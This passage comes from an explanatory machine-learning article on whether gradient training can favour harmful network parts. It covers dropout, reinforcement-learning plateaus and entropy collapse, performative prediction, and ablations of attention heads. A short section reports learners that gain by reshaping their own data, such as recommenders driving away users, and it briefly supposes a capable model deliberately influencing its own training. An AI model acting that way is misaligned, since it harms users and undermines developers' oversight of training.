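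Dropout is meant to prevent co-adaptation, in which a neuron is useful only alongside several other specific neurons. In ordinary training, the gradient for a neuron's weights depends on what the other neurons are currently doing, so one neuron can end up correcting another's mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues argue that such arrangements can fit the training data well but tend to fail on new data. If dropout keeps each neuron with probability 0.5, a group of five neurons that works only as a complete set is intact for one example in 32 on average, so training favours neurons that are useful in many different groups.

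They compare this to conspiracies, arguing that ten conspiracies of five people are probably a better way to cause havoc than one that needs fifty people to all play their parts. If each person is 90% reliable, a group of five succeeds 59% of the time and a group of fifty only 0.5% of the time.

### One objective for all the thinned networks

Although the network changes with every example, dropout has a single training objective, the expected loss over all random selections of neurons. The gradient for one selection is a noisy estimate of the expected loss's gradient and is correct on average. The shared-loss argument therefore still applies, with the expected loss as the shared loss and the usual qualifications about noise and large steps.

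For linear regression, one can write the expected loss out. Let the inputs be x₁, x₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and let the right answer be y. Each input stays with probability p, so the average output is p(x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …). An on–off variable with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and the selections are independent, so the variance of the output is p(1 − p)(x₁²w₁² + x₂²w₂² + …). The expected squared error is the squared error of the average output plus this variance:

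(y − p(x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …))² + p(1 − p)(x₁²w₁² + x₂²w₂² + …).

The second term resembles weight decay, but it penalises a weight more if its input is large. Srivastava and colleagues give the same result for a whole dataset and note that no such simple formula is available for deep networks.

Suppose there are two inputs, both equal to 1, and the right answer is 1. Without dropout, the weights (5, −4) and (½, ½) both fit perfectly. With p = 0.5, these are the squared errors:

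| Inputs present | (5, −4) | (½, ½) | (⅔, ⅔) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| First only | 16 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Second only | 25 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 10.5 | 0.375 | 0.33 |

The weights (5, −4) are co-adapted, because either one alone gives an output far from the target of 1. The pair that minimizes the dropout objective is (⅔, ⅔). Dropout halves these weights after training, so the finished network outputs ⅔ instead of 1 and has a squared error of 0.11. As with weight decay, the weights that minimize the objective may not minimize the task loss.

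### Why sex might favour good mixers

Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes that work well together. Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues argue in *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution* (2008) that this is an integral part of how sex works, even though passing on a successful combination intact seems better. In their simulations, selection with sex favoured variants that performed well across many combinations, a property they call mixability. Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat define a variant's mixability in *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* (2020) as the average fitness of all possible genotypes that contain it, counting each genotype once.

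Imagine two genes with three variants each, and the following fitness for each combination:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| A3 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

In an asexual population, offspring inherit whole combinations, so A1B1 eventually takes over. If the variants start equally common and mix freely in every generation, only about a third of A1's partners are B1, and A1 does badly with the others. A2 and B2 then spread instead, although A2B2 is slightly less fit than A1B1. The Simons Foundation (2010) describes simulations by the mixability researchers that show the same contrast.

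Vasylenko and colleagues also tested whether a small sample of combinations is enough to identify which variant mixes better. They simulated one generation of 2,000 individuals with 16 genes and two variants of each, which allows 65,536 combinations. Only 4.3% of these arose. When one variant's mixability was about 1.1% higher than the other's, it spread more in 58% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. With differences of 8% or more, and with random fluctuations in reproduction removed, the better mixer spread more in at least 98% of trials. Dropout relies on similar sampling, since it trains only a few of the possible thinned networks and the shared weights have to work in the rest.

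Srivastava and colleagues cite mixability as a motivation for dropout. A gene doesn't have the same partners in every generation, and a neuron trained with dropout likewise has to be useful alongside a random selection of other neurons. But biologists don't agree on why sex is so widespread, as Livnat and Papadimitriou (2016) acknowledge in *Sex as an Algorithm*, and mixability is only one of several explanations. Dropout could work even if the biological theory were wrong.

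### Does dropout restrain selfish parts?

Elmore saw no direct counterpart to recombination in gradient descent. A reader suggested dropout, arguing that it would disrupt a harmful part by changing some of its neurons and leaving others alone. But the reader worried that dropout might favour harmful parts with built-in redundancy.

Recombination threatens the t haplotype because it can separate the poison from the antidote. The closest equivalent in the regression example is the pair (5, −4), in which the second weight corrects the first one's excess. Dropout also separates these two weights. At p = 0.5, the slopes of the expected loss are 2 for the first weight and −2.5 for the second, so gradient descent moves both towards zero.

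However, the poison and antidote gain by disabling rival sperm, whereas the two weights have no rivals. Without dropout, the weights' slopes are zero, so they don't grow. Dropout breaks up their fragile cooperation, but they weren't gaining at the network's expense.

Mixability theory is also about cooperation. Livnat and Papadimitriou show that, when differences in fitness are small, evolution with sex is mathematically equivalent to a repeated game between genes. Every gene in this game has the same payoff, the fitness of the organism, and they say that there are no conflicts. The theory can therefore explain why genes that work well with many other genes spread, but not what stops a gene from spreading at the organism's expense. Preventing that requires a rule such as fair meiosis.

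Dropout also reshuffles partners differently. Sex can replace a gene's partner with another variant, whereas dropout removes a neuron's partner and later brings the same one back. Dropout can't make inheritance fair either, because no neuron leaves more copies than another.

Dropout can still remove some harmful parts that ordinary gradient descent leaves in place. In the earlier example of two faulty components, the loss was x + y − xy, and both slopes were zero at x = y = 1. If each component is present with probability 0.5, the expected loss becomes

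0.5x + 0.5y − 0.25xy,

and both slopes are 0.25. When one component is missing, the slope of the other reflects the damage it does, so both shrink.

Dropout is less effective against a single harmful part behind a loss barrier, as in the earlier one-parameter example. Suppose dropout removes the whole part half the time. The loss is lower when the part is missing, but the gradient for its weights is then zero. When the part is present, that gradient is almost zero, as before. Gradient descent therefore doesn't shrink the part, even though the network does better without it.

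Real dropout removes neurons separately, so a part is often only partly present. If the harmful part consists of two neurons that each supply half its strength, gradient descent on the expected loss shrinks it at first. But the shrinking stops at about 94% of the part's original strength, which is not enough to cross the barrier.

The concern about redundancy has some basis, because dropout rewards spreading a useful signal over several copies. In the regression example with p = 0.5, the lowest expected loss is 0.5 with one input, 0.33 with two identical inputs and 0.09 with ten. This is consistent with Sager and colleagues' finding that dropout spread out the modular-addition circuit. Srivastava and colleagues reply that copying every neuron is a poor defence against dropout, for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to protect it against noise. In a network of limited size,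 copies take up neurons that could detect something new.

Redundancy alone doesn't help a harmful part, though. The two faulty components back each other up, but dropout still shrinks both, because extra copies lower the expected loss only if what they compute is useful.

### Effects on accuracy and co-adaptation

The early results with dropout were strong. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network without special tricks was 160 errors. Hinton and colleagues reduced this to about 130 by dropping half the neurons between input and output, and to about 110 by also dropping 20% of the pixels. Srivastava and colleagues reported lower error rates on other tasks as well:

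| Task | Comparable network without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers in street photos | 3.95% | 2.55% |
| Small photos, 10 classes | 14.98% | 12.61% |
| Small photos, 100 classes | 43.48% | 37.20% |
| Speech sounds | 23.4% | 21.8% |
| News topics | 31.05% | 29.62% |

Dropout accounted for only part of the improvement on digits, because the researchers also limited the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector. When the 2014 paper compared methods on one network, this limit alone gave an error rate of 1.35%, and adding dropout reduced it to 1.05%. Weight decay alone gave 1.62%, or 1.25% with dropout. Training with dropout also took two to three times longer.

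The evidence that dropout reduces co-adaptation is weaker. Srivastava and colleagues trained two networks, one with dropout and one without, to compress and reconstruct images of digits, and compared pictures of what each neuron detected. Many neurons in the network trained with dropout detected edges, strokes or spots, while individual neurons in the other network didn't seem to detect anything meaningful. They concluded that dropout breaks up co-adaptations and that this is probably the main reason it improves performance on new data.

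The pictures are suggestive, but they don't measure how much the neurons depend on one another. The two networks also had similar errors on test images, so this comparison doesn't show that simpler features improve accuracy. A more direct test would remove neurons one at a time and in groups, and check whether the damage from removing a group differs from the sum of the damage from removing each of its neurons alone.

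### Dropout in language models

Dropout helps mainly when a network would otherwise overfit by fitting peculiarities of its training data that don't carry over to new data. Srivastava and colleagues found no benefit with only 100 or 500 training digits, which the network could memorise despite dropout's noise. The benefit grew with more data, then declined as overfitting lessened.

Developers usually train large language models on most of their pretraining text only once, so the models have little opportunity to overfit. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports that developers no longer use dropout when they pretrain these models. Older models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5 dropped 10% of their units.

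Liu and colleagues tested whether dropout should be left out of pretraining. They trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, and versions of Pythia with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They compared no dropout with drop rates of 10% to 30%, and also tried using dropout for only the first 35% of training. Models without dropout were better at predicting held-out text, grammar tests and question answering, and marginally better at logical inference between sentences. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a 15% drop rate hurt performance less than a 30% rate. These experiments show no benefit from dropout when a model is trained on its data once, though they don't include the largest current models.

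Liu and colleagues also tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. One editing method worked better on models trained without dropout, while another worked equally well on models trained with or without it. The researchers suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, so the fact is harder to change. This would be an example of the redundancy that Elmore's reader had in mind. However, the researchers didn't look for the copies directly, and the explanation is uncertain because dropout didn't hinder the second method.

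Dropout may still be useful when a model sees the same data repeatedly. Liu and colleagues used it when they fine-tuned their BERT models, including those they had pretrained without it, for two or three passes through smaller datasets.

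## Reinforcement learning, where the policy shapes its own training data

In ordinary supervised training, a network's outputs have no effect on which examples it sees next. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, helps determine its training data. A policy that never opens a certain door gets no data about the room behind it, so an established behaviour could persist by limiting what the network learns from. The shared-loss argument assumes fixed data, which is not the case here, but it can still hold if the gradient accounts for the policy's influence on the data.

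### The policy gradient

Suppose the policy chooses action a with probability π(a) and the action earns a reward r(a). The expected reward J is the sum of π(a)r(a) over all actions. The slope of π(a) equals π(a) times the slope of log π(a), so

∇J = the average of r(a)∇log π(a), over actions drawn from the policy.

A program can estimate this average by acting, and it doesn't need the rewards of actions it hasn't tried. Each sample changes the parameters to make the chosen action more likely, in proportion to its reward.

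The formula also works for sequences of actions. The probability of a sequence is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the network's parameters. The gradient still accounts for how each action affects which situations arise later. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (2019) treats the method as noisy steps up the slope of one function, the expected return, where the return is the total reward with later rewards discounted. Subtracting a baseline from the return, such as the average return in that situation, doesn't change the expected gradient. The difference is called the advantage.

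The earlier example with two choices in a row illustrates this. The probability of earning the reward was σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), and its slope with respect to θ₂ is σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). If the program makes the right first choice only 10% of the time, the slope for θ₂ is a tenth of what it would be if the first choice were always right. So θ₁ controls how much useful data θ₂ gets, but both parameters are updated to increase the same function. With exact gradients and small steps, no part's own update lowers the expected return.

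The common shortcut that Nota and Thomas examined lacks this guarantee. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) interprets the shortcut as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return.

### When the better action is rare

Even an exact gradient can be slow to replace an established habit. Suppose a program chooses between two actions, picking the better one with probability p = σ(θ), and the better one earns 1 more reward than the other. The slope of the expected reward with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is close to 0 when the program rarely picks the better action. Training on labels that mark the better action as correct, with the usual cross-entropy loss, would instead give a gradient of size 1 − p, which is close to 1 in the same situation.

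| Probability of the better action | Push from rewards | Push from labels | Batches of 64 without the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | almost none |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 53% |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.999 | 94% |

At a probability of 1%, the push from rewards is 25 times weaker than at 50%. Under gradient flow, raising the probability from 1% to 50% takes about 108 units of time, nearly half of it spent getting from 1% to 2%. With labels, the same increase takes about 5.6 units. The habit slows its own replacement because it takes up most of the samples, and this can happen without any part of the network aiming for it.

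The effect of batches that contain only the worse action depends on the baseline. If training subtracts the batch's average reward, these batches don't change the policy. Without a baseline, if the worse action earns 0.5 and the better one 1, they make the worse action more likely. The other 47% of batches outweigh this effect on average, but an optimizer that used only the sign of each batch's slope would drift toward the worse action.

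With three actions, the best one can lose ground even when the gradient is exact. Suppose three answers have these probabilities and rewards, and each has its own parameter:

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Change in probability per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 70% | 0.6 | +3.3 points |
| Best | 1% | 1.0 | −0.03 points |
| Worst | 29% | 0.2 | −3.3 points |

The established answer earns more than the average reward of 0.488 and is already common, so its probability grows quickly. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, this growth slightly reduces the best answer's share. The best answer starts to recover once the worst has almost disappeared, but by then it is rarer than before. The expected reward rises throughout, so the established answer's gain doesn't reduce the policy's current performance, but it delays further improvement.

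### Samples, old data and substitute objectives

Practical methods depart from the exact gradient in several ways. Finite samples add noise, but with fresh data and a suitable baseline the estimate is still correct on average. Reusing data is a larger departure because the samples come from an older policy. Many methods therefore maximise a surrogate objective, the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

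where A is the advantage and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Clipping keeps the second ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

Before the first update on a batch, ρ equals 1 and the surrogate has the same gradient as the expected return. After that, the gradients can differ. If ε = 0.2, a successful action with an old probability of 1% gets no further push from that batch once it reaches 1.2%, while one at 50% can rise to 60%. The surrogate is a single function for each batch but changes whenever training collects new data, so the shared-loss argument doesn't cover the whole run.

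GRPO, a common method for training language models, samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For rewards of 0 or 1 and very large groups, this turns the gradient of a question's success rate J into the gradient of 2 arcsin √J. All parameters still follow the gradient of one function, but rare successes count for more. The gradient at a 1% success rate is then a fifth as large as at 50%, instead of a twenty-fifth. But at a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no success, and those groups provide no gradient.

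Training a model on its own outputs as if they were fixed data removes the reward altogether. Suppose a model gives one answer 1% of the time and another 99%, and training repeatedly refits its probabilities to 64 of its own answers. The rare answer has a 53% chance of vanishing in the first round. Its average share over many runs stays at 1%, but in any single run one answer eventually takes over, and 99% of the time it is the common one. An answer's chance of taking over depends only on its initial share, not on whether it is better. Biologists call the same process genetic drift.

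### Ray interference

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, study what happens when several skills share both a network and a stream of data. They identify two conditions that together make learning stall:

- The skills interfere, so that improving one makes another worse.
- A skill learns more slowly when it performs badly, because it produces little useful data.

Their simplest example has two situations and two actions. Imagine a red light that calls for the left button and a green light that calls for the right one. The network has a separate parameter for each light and a shared parameter that favours the left button in both cases. If R and G are the success rates for red and green, gradient flow gives

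dR/dt = 2R²(1 − R)² − R(1 − R)G(1 − G),

and the same equation with R and G exchanged for green. The subtracted term comes from the shared parameter. Starting from 30% success on red and 5% on green, the equations give approximately:

| Time | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 5% |
| 5 | 78% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 96% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 98% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 99% | 7% |
| 110 | 96% | 49% |

Red improves quickly and pushes the shared parameter towards the left button, which makes green worse. Green starts to recover only after red has almost nothing left to learn, and by then green's success rate is so low that it learns very slowly. Green would reach a 50% success rate at about time 12 if it had its own network.

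Schaul and colleagues call a region winner-take-all if only one of the two skills improves there. When success on both is near zero, about 59% of starting points lie in such a region, assuming they are spread evenly in all directions. In simulations that started with an average success rate of 10%, a fifth of the runs crossed a plateau where total progress slowed to 0.00001 per unit of time or less. Without sampling noise, about half of the learning paths from the same starting level met a plateau flat enough to make learning ten times slower than necessary.

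Removing either condition eliminated the problem. The researchers tested this by giving each situation its own parameters, and separately by keeping the shared parameter but choosing actions at random or training on labelled answers. Even mixing in 10% random actions gives a skill with no success some useful data.

With eight interfering skills, the network typically learned about three before reaching its first plateau, then learned the rest one at a time. Each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. Deeper and wider networks behaved much like the simple one.

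These results come from very small problems. Schaul and colleagues suggest that similar interference may explain plateaus in some video games, but they note that many complex reinforcement-learning tasks show no plateaus. In the two-light example, red's gains temporarily make green worse, but the total success rate, which is the network's objective, rises throughout. With exact gradients, both skills can eventually reach 100%. Learning them together still takes longer than learning them separately.

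### Easy problems and hard problems

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, report a similar effect in a language model with 4 billion parameters. They selected hard mathematics problems that the model almost never solved, then trained it with reinforcement learning on those problems alone or together with easier ones. These are the percentages solved afterwards. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and those columns use one attempt per problem:

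| Training problems | Hard, one attempt | Hard, 16 attempts | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard only | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| Hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |

Adding easy problems made the model much worse at solving the hard ones on a single attempt, which Qu and colleagues attribute to ray interference. A larger set of easy problems can also leave a smaller share of training for the hard ones, which would lower those scores without any interference. But in a separate experiment with two problems, adding an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one considerably, while adding an equally easy but related problem slowed it much less.

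The model's competition scores rose when easy problems were added, so the model as a whole did not simply get worse. The researchers also kept most of the progress on hard problems by showing the model the beginning of a human-written solution during some attempts, so that it succeeded often enough to get a gradient. With about 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, these hints raised the single-attempt score on hard problems from 2.2% to 14.0%, measured without hints.

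### Entropy collapse

A policy's entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability over its possible actions. A policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69, while one that splits them 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.056. For language models, the actions are usually tokens, and researchers average the entropy over the positions in a text.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. Entropy fell close to zero when nothing was done to preserve it. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the performance gain occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

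Performance R closely followed the entropy H according to

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and data. The formula predicts a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. For one family of models, fitting it to the first 36 steps predicted final performance 200 steps later with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. Cui and colleagues caution that the formula may not be universal, since other researchers have seen different patterns.

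They also derive why entropy falls. If every action in a situation has its own parameter, one small policy-gradient step changes the entropy by approximately

−η × the covariance of log π(a) and π(a)A(a).

Entropy therefore falls when actions that are already likely also have high advantages. In the two-action example, entropy rises while the better action's probability grows from 1% to 50%, then falls as that probability grows further. Training should reduce entropy if the most likely action is the best one. If it isn't, better actions may become too rare to sample before training has reinforced them.

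Several later papers identify where the concentration comes from. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause, and that stronger collapse goes with less reliable confidence. In *UloRL* (2025), entropy rose in all three models tested when training on correct answers skipped tokens that the model already gave a high probability. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) reports that a few tokens can have a disproportionate effect, based on 50 training steps with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) finds that clipping contributes too, because the upper limit on ρ lowers entropy, although the lower limit raises it. The paper isolates this effect by analysing random rewards, which give the model nothing to learn.

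Cui and colleagues propose blocking or penalising updates to tokens with high covariance. *Recipe*, the documentation for their method in the verl training library, reports average improvements over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. This suggests that ordinary training fell short of the performance these models could achieve.

But high entropy alone doesn't ensure that a policy improves. Qu and colleagues found that rewarding entropy made it grow out of control without making more hard problems solvable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training runs, describes a run in which entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated without a trend. It also reports that blocking high-covariance updates slowed collapse but didn't always prevent it. It's uncertain whether low entropy causes the plateau, and *Exploration vs Exploitation*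 (2025) points to earlier work in which deliberately reducing entropy improved performance.

Entropy collapse looks more like a selfish takeover than most of the earlier cases, because common behaviours become more common and may hold back later progress. But a behaviour may depend on parameters throughout the network, and the same parameters may support its alternatives, so a behaviour isn't the same as a part of the network. These measurements track token probabilities, so they can't identify a part that gained at the whole network's expense.

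### Stable on its own data but not optimal

A network can also shape its data outside reinforcement learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers often respond to changing data by retraining, but each round treats the latest data as fixed.

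Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2θ. Retraining on the data from the current forecast sets θ to 0.2 + 0.2θ and eventually settles at θ = 0.25. (Their version also has the mirror-image case, where the same θ makes tails more likely.)

| | Forecast | True probability | Expected squared error |
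|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.25, stable under retraining | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| θ = 0.33, lowest error | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The stable forecast is exactly right about the data it produces. The other forecast is too confident, but it still does better because it makes the coin more predictable. Retraining would move θ away from the better value because it ignores the forecast's effect on the coin.

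Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a point near the optimum if the loss is strongly convex and sufficiently regular and the data depend only weakly on the model. Strong convexity means that the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, which is generally not true of neural networks. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable solutions can be far from optimal. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining generally doesn't settle at the optimum.

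When a network's outputs affect its training data, a part of the network can gain at the whole's expense. Suppose a network makes two forecasts, and a part of strength s reduces the error of the first to (1 − s)². Publishing the first forecast makes the second outcome more erratic, which adds an unavoidable error of 2s² to the second forecast. The gradient computed on current data treats this added error as fixed, so training increases s from 0 to 1. The total error falls from 1 to about 0.67 at s = 1/3, then rises to 2.

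Removing the part would raise the error on the existing data from 2 to 3, so ablation on that data would make the part look useful. Only new data would show that removal reduces the error to 1. An exact gradient of the total error, including the effect on the data, would stop the part at 1/3. This invented example passes the test for selfish parts, since the part's influence grows and the network does worse, both because training leaves out the network's influence on its data. But the part would grow just as much if it did no harm, whereas the t haplotype gains because it disables its rivals.

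### Incentives to change the data

A learner could also improve its score by changing its data instead of getting better at its task. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) discusses a news recommender that is scored on how well it predicts clicks. It could raise its score by predicting its current users better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive to change the data is present if doing so would raise the score, and hidden if the learning method wouldn't learn to act on it.

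In a simple test, a model predicts two random numbers at each step, both with a mean of zero. The best immediate forecast is zero for each. But a forecast above 0.5 for one of them removes all variation from the other at the next step. If both normally have a variance of 1, forecasting just above 0.5 for that number at every step reduces the long-run total squared error per step from 2 to just over 1.25.

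Ordinary stochastic gradient descent passes the test by forecasting zero, because its gradient does not reward making later data easier. Adding population-based training can change the result. This method runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners whose forecasts happen to make later data easier score better, so they are copied more often. In a simulated recommendation system, adding population-based training also made users' interests change earlier, faster and more strongly.

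The researchers tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner wouldn't benefit from data it had made easier. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommendation system. They also found that some reinforcement learners designed to maximize only the immediate reward still learned to sacrifice it for later rewards.

Unlike gradient descent, population-based training meets Lewontin's conditions for selection. But it copies whole learners, so all the parts of a successful learner spread together, and its score improves. The harm is to the users or to the developers' intended goal. A sufficiently capable model might also deliberately influence its own training, but that would be a strategy of the whole policy, not a gain for one part at the expense of the rest.

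## Trained components whose removal improves performance

If gradient descent favoured parts that gain at the network's expense, some trained networks should perform better with those parts removed. Researchers have tested this by ablating parts of trained networks, and have found many ablations that raise a test score. But training minimises the average loss over all the training data, while most tests cover a narrow slice of what a network learned to do, so a higher score doesn't establish that the part made the network worse overall.

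### Attention heads in a translation model

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) studied a model that translates English into French. Its encoder, which reads the English sentence, has six layers of 16 attention heads each. The researchers set the output of one encoder head at a time to zero and measured BLEU, a score for how closely the translations match human ones. The intact model scored 36.05. Removing a head changed the score by a statistically significant amount in only 8 of the 96 cases, and in four of those the score rose by 0.15 to 0.24.

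At a 1% threshold, about one of 96 heads with no effect would appear significant by chance, so the eight significant results are hard to dismiss. The effects of removing heads also correlated with those on a second test set in a different style. Some ablations also raised the accuracy of a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. But the translation gains were below 1% of the BLEU score, and BLEU is not the training loss. The model was trained to give high probability to the next word of a human translation, and an ablation can worsen those probabilities while slightly improving the finished translations.

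There is also a more general reason to expect such heads. To rank heads, Michel and colleagues computed the slope of the loss with respect to each head's gate on many examples. They averaged the absolute values because positive and negative slopes would otherwise cancel. Once training without weight decay has settled, the average slope with respect to every gate is zero on the training data. Unless a head's slope is zero on every example, turning the head up slightly would reduce the loss on some examples, and turning it down slightly would reduce the loss on others. A test made up of the second kind of example will give a better score when researchers turn the head down slightly.

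### Negative heads in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a drink to someone. The right next word is "Mary", not "John". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution in a sentence about three unrelated people. Doing this to three of the heads sharply reduced the difference between the two logits, but doing it to heads 10.7 and 11.10 (the numbers give the layer and the head) increased it. These two "negative name movers" attend to a name and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model hedge, which would limit the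 loss when its prediction is wrong.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) tested head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. Replacing the head's output with its average raised the loss slightly, on the order of 0.01 on a loss of about 3.03, so the head helps on the kind of text the model learned from.

Researchers call the main function of head 10.7 copy suppression. Earlier layers may predict that a word from the context will come next, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and". Head 10.7 then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". When the researchers deleted everything the head does except this, they preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. In the sentences about Mary and John, the same mechanism hurts performance, because earlier heads correctly predict "Mary",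 which is already in the context, and head 10.7 suppresses it.

It is uncertain why training produces such heads. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits the theory that the head hedges. But the head may have formed to correct crude copying by earlier layers, with only an incidental effect on confidence. A third theory is that it compensates for GPT-2 using the same matrix to read and produce words. This theory can't explain every case, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

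### How a useful part can hurt one task

An invented example makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose a model has to choose between a word that has already appeared and a new one. In a quarter of the text, the name sentences, the repeated word is always right. In the rest it is right 60% of the time. The model can't tell the two kinds of text apart. Without a certain part it gives the repeated word a probability of 95%, and with the part 70%. These are the average losses, using the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right word:

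| | Without the part | With the part |
|---|---|---|
| Name sentences | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Other text | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| All text | 0.93 | 0.61 |

In a test that uses only name sentences, removing the part raises the difference between the two logits from 0.85 to 2.94. Yet every premise of the shared-loss argument holds, and the part has exactly the strength that minimises the average loss, because the repeated word is right in 70% of all cases.

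In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) prove that gradient descent can create a head like this. Their toy model has three attention heads and handles two equally common tasks. One of the inputs should have a weight of 0 in task A and, say, 2 in task B. The model has to use the same weight in both tasks, so the best compromise is 1, which gives each task an average squared error of 1.

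Starting from small random weights, gradient descent concentrates each input in a single head. The disputed input has a 4/9 probability of ending up in a head that carries neither of the other two inputs. In that case, removing the head lowers the error on task A to 0 but raises the error on task B to 4. The average error doubles, but anyone who measures only task A would consider the ablation a complete success.

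### Heads that copy false examples

Some ablations help because the test presents a situation that is rare in training. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, then a new case to classify. In some prompts all the labels were wrong in a consistent way, such as every vegetable being labelled a sport. With 40 examples, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points less accurate after wrong labels than after correct ones.

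Halawi and colleagues looked for attention heads in GPT-J that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new case. They used a toy dataset to pick the five strongest, about 1% of the model's heads, and set their outputs to zero. Over 14 other datasets, this narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect example labels by 38.9% on average, with only a small loss when the labels were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped. The five chosen heads, which the researchers call false induction heads, raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the right one.

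Zeroing all the later attention heads had a similar effect in GPT-J, but not in every model:

| Model | Wrong labels, intact | Wrong labels, ablated | Correct labels, intact | Correct labels, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 54.2% | 54.1% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 61.7% | 60.9% |

Continuing a pattern from the context usually predicts text well, and consistently wrong labels are presumably rare in training data. Whether copying such labels does harm depends on what the user wants. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a related mechanism in models that learn "off-by-one addition" from examples such as 1 + 1 = 3, where the task is to follow the unusual rule.

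Halawi and colleagues also found that reading out predictions from an intermediate layer, skipping all the later ones, improved accuracy on most datasets even when the labels were correct. They suggest that the pretraining objective may not match the classification tasks.

### Simplifying weight matrices

An ablation can also remove a portion of a weight matrix, using the same decomposition into simple patterns as Muon. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, kept only the strongest patterns in one matrix of a trained model and deleted the rest, a method they call LASER. They chose the matrix and the number of patterns on 20% of each dataset and tested on the other 80%. These are some of their results for GPT-J:

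| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (CounterFact) | 13.1% | 24.0% | 5.78 | 5.05 |
| Gender in short biographies | 70.9% | 97.5% | 3.86 | 4.20 |
| Profession in short biographies | 75.6% | 82.1% | 4.64 | 4.91 |
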